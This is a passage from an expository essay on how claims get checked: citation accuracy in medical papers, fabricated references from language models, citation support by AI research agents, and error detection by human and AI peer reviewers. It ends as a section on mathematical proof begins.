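An extended version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes related attempts that also failed to beat the model. In one, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 but not search the web. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. In another, the researchers used a version of SAFE to split answers from the main experiment into facts and search for each one. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. Claim-by-claim checking works best when a search can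 settle each fact, but many of these questions required trained judgement about how a legal rule or medical finding applied.

The extended version also reports on ten people who researched the same 48 questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer lowered the main participants' scores, but the result suggests that a person and a model would work better together if the person reached an answer before reading the model's.

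If a person and a model answer the same two-choice questions independently, and one is right 73% of the time and the other 75%, they will agree on about 61% of the questions, and about 89% of the answers they agree on will be right. An expert would need to check the questions they disagree on. The accuracy of the agreed answers would be lower if the same questions are hard for both. A person who reads the model's answer first also loses much of the independence this calculation assumes.

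## Citations and whether they support the claim

The freelancers in Recchia's experiment had to find their own evidence for or against GPT-4's answers. A citation names the source, so a checker doesn't have to search for it. A stranger can then repeat the check the author should have made, and if the source doesn't support the claim, the mistake is public under the author's name.

Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemic Alignment* that someone reading a language model's answer has to trust the model if the answer has no citation. A citation lets the reader find the source and judge whether it supports the answer, though either step can fail.

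Suppose a paper says that a drug halves the risk of stroke in people over 70, and cites a trial. A checker has to establish that the trial exists, that it studied this drug and strokes, and that it found the drug halved the risk in people over 70. A trial of the drug's effect on stroke that enrolled only people under 60 would meet the first two conditions but not the third. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, note that every reference implies both that a source exists and that it supports the claim. A reference is fabricated if the cited work does not exist, and a citation is unsupported if the work exists but does not support the claim.

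A catalogue can show whether a work exists, but someone has to read the work to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Even if it does, the claim may be false because the source is wrong.

### How well people cite

Researchers have been comparing citations in medical papers with their sources since the 1980s. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 such studies, which covered about 32,000 statements attributed to a source. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements misrepresented the source in some way.

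About half of the errors were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. The estimated rate of major errors was 8.0%. In one example, the authors wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources they cited never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

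*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, found a total quotation error rate of 25.4%. Citing did not improve between the two analyses. Some of the original studies had counted errors per reference instead of per statement, and papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this, the rate in the older studies was 17.0%, and they found no trend over nearly four decades. The rate varies so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

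Most of these citations came from peer-reviewed articles, so the 16.9% had passed whatever checks the co-authors, reviewers and editors made. In a paper with 30 references, each cited 1.56 times on average, a rate of 8% means that about four citations don't support the claim. Those claims may still be true, and other sources may support them, but a reader can't confirm them from the cited sources.

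Some authors make these errors because they haven't read what they cite. In the early 2000s, Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, estimated how many from the misprints in citations to a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two authors are unlikely to make the same slip independently, so at least 196 − 45 = 151 of them had probably copied the reference from someone else's list. If the other 45 had all consulted the original, the share of readers would be

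45/196 ≈ 0.23.

This estimate falls slightly after allowing for people who made a new misprint while copying, and Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20%. The true share is probably higher. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they acknowledge that citations with misprints are not a representative sample, because people who misprint a citation are less likely to have read the paper. Some people also read a paper and then copy its details from another list to save typing.

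Surveys give much lower figures for unread citations, as one would expect when people report their own bad habits. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports that 11% of participants admitted to copying citations from another reference list without ever reading the papers.

Even the papers that authors have read often had little influence on their research. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their own references. The authors said that 54% had little or no influence on their research choices. They also knew the contents of references found while writing the manuscript less well than those found at the start of the project, by about one point on a five-point scale. A late reference can still be accurate and useful to readers, but an author who has already written the sentence and is looking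 for support has less reason to read closely.

### References to works that don't exist

*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be misquoted and "occasionally even imaginary". Language models, which came decades later, have made imaginary sources much easier to produce. References follow a rigid format, so a model can fill one in with a real researcher's name, a likely title and a well-known journal. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references on computer science topics, and the models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave.

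Topaz and colleagues examined 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles, to find out how many fabricated references reach print. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Software looked up the identifier attached to each of 97.1 million references and compared the record with the cited title. If they didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them listed the work. About 91% of the references it classed as fabricated actually were.

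The software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most affected papers had one or two, but in one paper on surgical techniques, 18 of the 30 references the software checked were fabricated.

The audit can't show who or what invented a particular reference. Besides AI, possible causes include deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. But the timing points to AI. Papers take months to appear, so Topaz and colleagues expected those written with chatbots to reach the archive from mid-2024, which is when the rate began to climb steeply. If the rate would have stayed near its 2023 level without chatbots, that level accounts for only about one in ten of the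 affected papers in early 2026. More paper-mill activity or changes in which journals the archive covers could explain some of the rest.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) used a different method on 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers before peer review. They searched for every title, whether or not the reference had an identifier, and calculated the share they couldn't find. Some real works are always missing from databases, so they treated the share missing before chatbots as the normal failure rate and counted only the excess. Projecting their data from August to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025.

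Zhao estimates that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were invented in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate implied by Topaz's figures for the end of that year. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many fabrications their software missed. The omitted references probably explain much of the difference. Zhao's method could also overcount if databases have become slower to list real works. Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than the total.

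Zhao and colleagues also found more missing works in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. This is evidence that AI caused much of the increase, but it doesn't prove where any single reference came from.

Journals removed few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors, reviewers and editors together therefore caught at most about 15% of them, although anyone can find such an error by searching for the title.

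The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had found in 53 papers accepted in 2025. Those papers were about 1% of the ones GPTZero scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each of them. Ansari classed 66 of the references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, which might have reassured a reviewer who only clicked the link. Two were unfinished templates, and one of these listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", so the reviewers probably did not read that entry.

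In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 77% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 42% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries without checking them.

An invented reference can also make later citations of the same nonexistent work harder to detect. Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in 16 papers. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for works that don't seem to exist. Someone who searches for the title may then find an entry and conclude that the work is real.

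### How well AI research agents cite

An AI research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with links to its sources. This should prevent most fabricated references, because the agent can copy the address of a page it has opened. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the sentence. Software did the first check, and another language model did the other two.

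| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page would usually miss the errors, which show up only when someone compares the page with the sentence that cites it.

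These rates are much lower than the 83% of statements that medical authors cite correctly, but the medical papers had been through co-authors and editors, while nobody edited the agents' reports. The test was also strict. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. Some of the failed citations were therefore probably acceptable, but this is unlikely to explain a rate as low as 39%.

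Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations became less accurate when the models could search more. As the limit on tool calls (searches or similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 90% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

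*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines where such errors arise in three systems in which some models search and summarise, others write notes, and one assembles the report. Models made few mistakes when they summarised a single document. In one system, MS-Agent, the model doing this made mistakes in 0.9% of its sentences, while the model that wrote the chapters made them in 62%. In another, AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the model that assembled it. About 31% of that model's errors were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or using a note that never had one.

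Medical authors make a similar mistake when they cite a review article for a result that the review took from someone else. Baethge and Jergas put the share of these secondary citations at about 5%. A claim can change or lose its source each time someone retells it. Hirsch and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the final writer excerpts from the sources instead of notes, and by telling it not to use uncited information. With both changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose about 5 percentage points.

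Some agents also cite web addresses that do not open. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested links from ten models and agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. To check whether these pages had ever existed, the researchers looked for them in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3–13% of all links were invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

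Three newer models replaced most of their dead links when Rao and colleagues gave them a short program that tests whether a web address works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the program but kept suggesting addresses that had already failed.

### What automatic checkers can and cannot do

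Several free programs now check whether the works in a reference list exist. They extract each title, author and identifier, search scholarly databases and flag anything that doesn't match. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. 33 of the references had a problem, such as a wrong title or a work that nobody could find, and the other 71 were sound.

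| Program | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. Almost a third of the references in this test were bad, so nearly half of its flags were right. The proportion is far lower in most journals. If 3 references in 1,000 are fabricated, a program with RefChecker's rates would flag all 3 along with about 500 real ones.

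Many of these false alarms came from practical problems, such as misreading a PDF or searching a database that didn't cover the work. Topaz's software shows that checks can be much more precise when references come with identifiers and the program searches several databases before flagging anything. False alarms also do less harm here than in most kinds of checking, because an author who has the cited paper can resolve one by sending a link. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers when they checked the final versions.

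None of this helps find citations that don't support the claim. These make up 8% of medical citations, about 30 times Zhao's estimate for invented references in PubMed Central. To find them, a program would have to obtain the full text of each cited source, locate the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

Language models can try to check whether a citation supports a claim, but their judgements need checking too. Hirsch and colleagues compared how their automatic judge and human annotators sorted 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" or "no issues". The judge chose the same category as the humans for 76% of the sentences.

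### A check that few readers make

Readers seem to treat a citation as a sign that somebody has already checked the claim. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations and others saw one or five. The researchers gave some of those who saw citations links taken at random from other people's questions.

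Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations increased trust further. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and "checking" meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Even this brief check may have removed the extra trust, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check.

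A norm that few people exercise can still work if many people read the same text. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of checking a particular citation. With 30 readers, the chance that at least one checks it is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

If 1% of readers check a citation, it takes about 300 readers to give a 95% chance that at least one will check it. An author who expects that many readers has good reason to be careful. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so even if 10% of readers check a given citation, about nine in ten of the chatbot's citations go unchecked.

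Public checking works only if the person who finds an error reports it and somebody corrects it. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of Topaz's audit. Readers who notice an unsupported citation may stop relying on it without telling anyone. That would help explain why medical authors cite no more accurately than in the 1980s, even though readers can now open most sources in seconds.

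## Peer review by people and by language models

Few readers check a paper's citations, but in peer review, a journal editor asks two or three researchers who work on the same subject to read the whole paper before it is published. They report on its strengths and faults, and the editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, describes the usual arrangement at the time, in which reviewers knew who had written the paper but authors didn't know who had reviewed it.

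Large computer science conferences use a similar process. At the AI conference NeurIPS, several reviewers score each paper without knowing who wrote it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, recommends a decision.

### How many errors reviewers find

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, 1998), Fiona Godlee and two colleagues planted eight errors in a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two of the eight errors. Smith adds that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they sign their reports or don't know the authors' names. Neither changed the number of errors they found.

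*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a larger BMJ trial of reviewer training. The 607 reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not list the others, which would make these rates look too low. But reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't, so stopping early can't explain most of the misses. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

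Some of the reviewers in Schroter's trial attended a workshop or used a self-taught package. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. According to a summary from ASAPbio, the advantage was gone six months later, although trained reviewers had become more likely to recommend rejection.

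Journals rarely depend on one reviewer. If three reviewers each have a detection rate of 0.29 and miss errors independently, together they find

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64

of the errors. About a third would remain even if the author corrected everything the reviewers found, and more if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

### When two committees judge the same paper

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (26%). The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More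 Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

A disagreement rate of 23% sounds low, but most submissions fail, so two committees would often agree by chance. Each committee in 2021 accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%

of them. The accepted papers show the inconsistency more clearly. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were ones the other rejected. A rejected paper in 2021 had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other committee.

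Much of this is difference of opinion, though tiredness or carelessness may explain some of it. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into a part that all of a paper's reviewers shared, a part that reflected the reviewer's general generosity, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the effect of generosity, the shared part and the remainder were almost equal, so about half of the variation in the adjusted scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

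Few of the disagreements seem to have been about serious errors. In 2021 the organisers accepted any paper that either committee recommended, unless it had a "fatal flaw", and they rejected only four papers for that reason. The committees mostly disagreed about whether a sound paper was interesting or important enough. The experiments therefore measure how well review selects papers, and provide little evidence about how well it detects errors. Two committees could also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted the papers with the most references.

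Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used published review scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another AI conference. The rate showed no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew about 24-fold. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat overestimated the consistency of review.

### What else review might do

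Peer review that finds a third of the errors could still improve the literature by keeping weak papers out. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that review scores had no relation to later citations among accepted papers, but that rejected papers that appeared elsewhere received more citations if their scores had been higher. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones, though citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

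Review may also improve the papers that pass. *An overview of the peer review process in biomedical sciences* cites a study in which about 400 readers, who didn't know which version they had, rated manuscripts higher after review and editing than before. Another study it cites found that most changes at one medical journal dealt with missing or excessive information, inaccuracies and poor organisation. Neither result separates the reviewers' contribution from the editors'.

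Deterrence is harder to measure, because authors who expect scrutiny may check their work more carefully before they submit it, and planted-error tests would not record the errors they removed. The prospect of review has not stopped authors from submitting invented references, most of which pass review. In 1997 Smith complained that nobody had ever compared peer review with publishing papers without it. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell how much of a journal's reliability comes from its reviewers and how much from its authors.

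Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study, is a stronger check. A reviewer sees only what the researchers chose to report, whereas a new experiment can reveal that a result was a fluke. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from psychology journals. It found statistically significant effects in only 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. Some replications probably failed by chance or because conditions differed, so the result does not mean that most of the original findings were false. It does show that the peer-reviewed papers gave readers far too much confidence in their findings. Replication is also slow and expensive, and as Hardwig observed, scientists seldom attempt it without a particular reason.

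### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Language models can review a paper in minutes, so researchers have given them the same kind of test that the BMJ used. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors in a first version were too simple, and the models found almost all of them. For the final version, Litvak also deleted important information, such as a sentence explaining how a study's main measure was calculated.

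The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

Litvak describes the systems as only partly correlated in what they find, but they missed the same errors far more often than independent reviewers would. Given the detection rates of the 11 configurations in the main results, the chance that all of them would independently miss a given error is less than 1 in 6,000. Independent reviewers with those rates would almost certainly have found all 100 errors between them, but all 11 configurations missed seven.

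All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had planned their study publicly in advance and had reported every measure they used. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer might ask about the missing statement, but no system did. An omission leaves nothing wrong on the page, so a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain to notice it.

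Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 had the best result, finding 71 planted errors, but it wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real weaknesses in the original papers. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 planted errors with 227 comments, so an author with limited time might prefer it.

A similar test suggests that the results aren't limited to psychology. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system found 71.6% of them, and six models together found 83.3%. That system was also open to the public, and its users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. When they disliked one, they usually complained that it was mistaken or trivial.

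### Models, instructions and tools

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) examined what makes an AI reviewer good at finding errors and also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a wrong sign in a minor term of an equation to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper. Three models reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and once with 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

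| Model | Astrophysics errors found, short request | Astrophysics errors found, long instructions | Machine-learning errors found, short request | Machine-learning errors found, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short request, the best model found more than five times as many errors as the worst. The long instructions helped the weaker models most. A reviewer can write a plausible report without verifying much, and a model given only a general request may do this. When the researchers let Claude run programs, it wrote none to check the astrophysics papers after the short request and 21 after the long instructions.

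Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which splits the job among several models and requires them to use outside tools. It runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims. It found 71% of the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine-learning ones.

Skepthical's clearest advantage was in astrophysics citations, where it found 47% of the planted errors and no other system found more than 27%. Claude was also able to download the cited papers but never did so. On machine-learning papers, Skepthical was no better at finding citation errors than the best single models, probably because those models already had information about many of the cited papers from training.

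To measure false alarms, the researchers had each system review unmodified copies of the papers, then used other models and software to judge the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require a count of the correct claims, which nobody made. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical had one of the lowest overall shares of clearly false objections, at 3–4%, but the researchers used its own mathematics component to judge the mathematical objections, which may have favoured it.

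### Why one audit found so little scrutiny

Alharbi (2026) reported much worse results in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* Two models reviewed 55 ICLR submissions containing 145 planted errors and found 12.1% of the errors. Telling the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average score of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models gave every group an average of at least 7. When Alharbi gave the models only the text of a paper, half of their reviews still described its figures.

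The choice of models probably explains most of the difference from the other tests. Alharbi used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which are older and weaker than GPT-5.5. Zubeldia found that three much newer models differed by about 50 percentage points when given the same papers and the same short request. Two small models that their developers had trained specifically on reviews or for error detection found less than 3% of the errors. The instructions given to the models also affected the results in both studies.

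The detection rate also depends on the kind of error, but the studies differ in too many ways to say by how much. The models Alharbi tested detected none of the planted errors that reversed a trend, such as "accuracy improves" changed to "accuracy degrades", but one model detected about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. For *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote passages in AI conference papers to create 1,164 contradictions. People who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might notice the poor fit before the contradiction. Litvak notes that nobody knows which errors are most common in real papers, so a system that finds 71% of planted errors could find a much larger or smaller share of real ones.

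### Comparing people and models on the same papers

GPT-5.5's 71% can't safely be compared with the roughly 30% that BMJ reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different and nobody gave Litvak's papers to human reviewers. The BMJ reviewers were also judging whole papers, including whether the research mattered, and most of those in Schroter's trial had nothing like a 978-line checklist. A fair test would give the model and the human reviewers the same papers, errors and instructions.

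Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, although they measured the quality of criticisms rather than detection rates. They collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, and had three AI systems review the manuscripts as first submitted. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

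| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistaken criticisms than the AI systems, but more of their points were minor. Part of that difference may come from the rules, which limited the AI systems to five criticisms and required quoted evidence for each. Human reviews followed no such format and averaged about nine criticisms. A person limited to five would probably leave out the minor ones. The ratings of significance are also the least certain part of the study, because two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

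The AI systems' mistakes often came from lacking knowledge of a narrow field's usual methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or treating small issues as serious. A specialist could recognise many of these mistakes quickly, but a new author might waste weeks answering them.

The study also allows a rough check on the BMJ's figures. About 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. By Pólya's method for two proofreaders, that overlap means a typical reviewer finds about 26% of what there is to criticise, which is close to the 25–33% in the planted-error tests. The closeness of the two estimates may be partly luck, since many criticisms are opinions and reviewers with different expertise look for different things.

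An AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, roughly the same share as another human would. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms were ones no human had made, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel would therefore probably catch problems the panel missed.

Adding several AI reviewers would help less, because they repeat one another. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one AI review with each criticism from another AI review of the same paper. In 21% of the pairs, both criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. An AI review contained about four criticisms, so two AI reviewers typically shared around three of them. Two human reviewers shared two or three out of nine. Three AI reviewers together raised less than half of the criticisms that a human reviewer made.

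Judging reviews by their text alone would give a misleading picture of these differences, because a long review full of specific references can still be wrong about the paper. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the reasoning in 3,563 reviews without showing it the papers. The model scored AI reviews much higher than human ones, but review length and conference accounted for 74% of the difference.

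### AI feedback for human reviewers

AI systems can also check reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025 in which a system built from several language models commented on more than 20,000 reviews. The system posted its suggestions an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and the reviewer could revise the review or ignore the suggestions. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), the system checked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone.

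About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback changed their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. In blind comparisons, researchers generally found the revised reviews more informative. This helps authors who would otherwise receive an unexplained comment such as "the experiments are weak." But the feedback system commented only on what reviewers had already written. It could help them withdraw a mistaken objection or explain a good one, but it wasn't designed to point out errors they had missed.

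### Too many papers to review

AI also adds to reviewers' work. ICLR received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,814 for 2026, and Alharbi puts the number of reviews needed for 2026 at about 80,000. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model of what may follow, which its creators call a "review death spiral". In this model, AI helps people write more papers, and overloaded reviewers judge them less accurately. Acceptance then depends more on luck, which encourages authors to submit weak papers and increases the load again. Only reviewers who are better at telling good papers from bad ones can stop the modeled spiral.

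Huang's estimates for ICLR show no clear sign of such a spiral up to 2025, since disagreement between committees did not rise reliably as submissions grew. The estimates do not cover 2026, when the increase in submissions was especially large. Some conferences are already using AI to meet the demand for reviews. AAAI, another AI conference, provided AI reviews for all 22,977 submissions to the main part of its 2026 meeting.

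STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to change how authors behave. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers, every submission is public and names its authors, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

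The rules rely more on deterring bad submissions than on detecting them. Reviewers normally see a bad submission in private, so it does its authors little harm, but a public one can damage their reputation even if the conference rejects it. The video makes it harder to submit a proof that none of the authors can explain. The limit of five papers has not kept the total down. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. There might have been more without the rules, and it is too early to know whether the papers are better.

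## Mathematical proof: referees, proof assistants and the Riemann hypothesis

STOC's video rule tests whether authors understand their own proofs. But a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it, and since the 1970s researchers have disagreed about whether anyone should trust a proof that no one has read.

### Why mathematicians believe theorems

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a written proof is rarely enough by itself to establish a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to one another, finding simpler versions and using the result in their own work. Any of these steps can expose an error, so confidence in the theorem grows with use. They cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that about 200,000 theorems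 appeared each year, and added that most never got this scrutiny because other mathematicians ignored them.

One of their examples shows that reading alone may not reveal an error in a proof. An American and a Japanese group had announced proofs of contradictory results about the same topological object, so at least one proof was wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third group then found another proof, which supported the American result.

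De Millo and colleagues criticized program verification, the practice of formally proving that a program meets its specification. They argued that such proofs are long and dull, so nobody retells them or builds on them, and people never come to trust them as they trust a good theorem. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". Even if the proof is valid, someone had to turn an informal idea of what the program should do into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that this translation was right.

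The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that an election can't decide which. Edsger Dijkstra had already dismissed an earlier version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". He wanted programmers to develop each program together with its proof so that both stayed short. Lamport was right about truth, but De Millo and colleagues were asking why people are justified in believing a proof. A reliable proof-checking program could provide that justification without readers. Such programs existed in 1979, but writing a proof in enough detail for one took so much work that few people tried.

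### A proof that exhausted its referees

Human checking had failed before. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only 11 years later.

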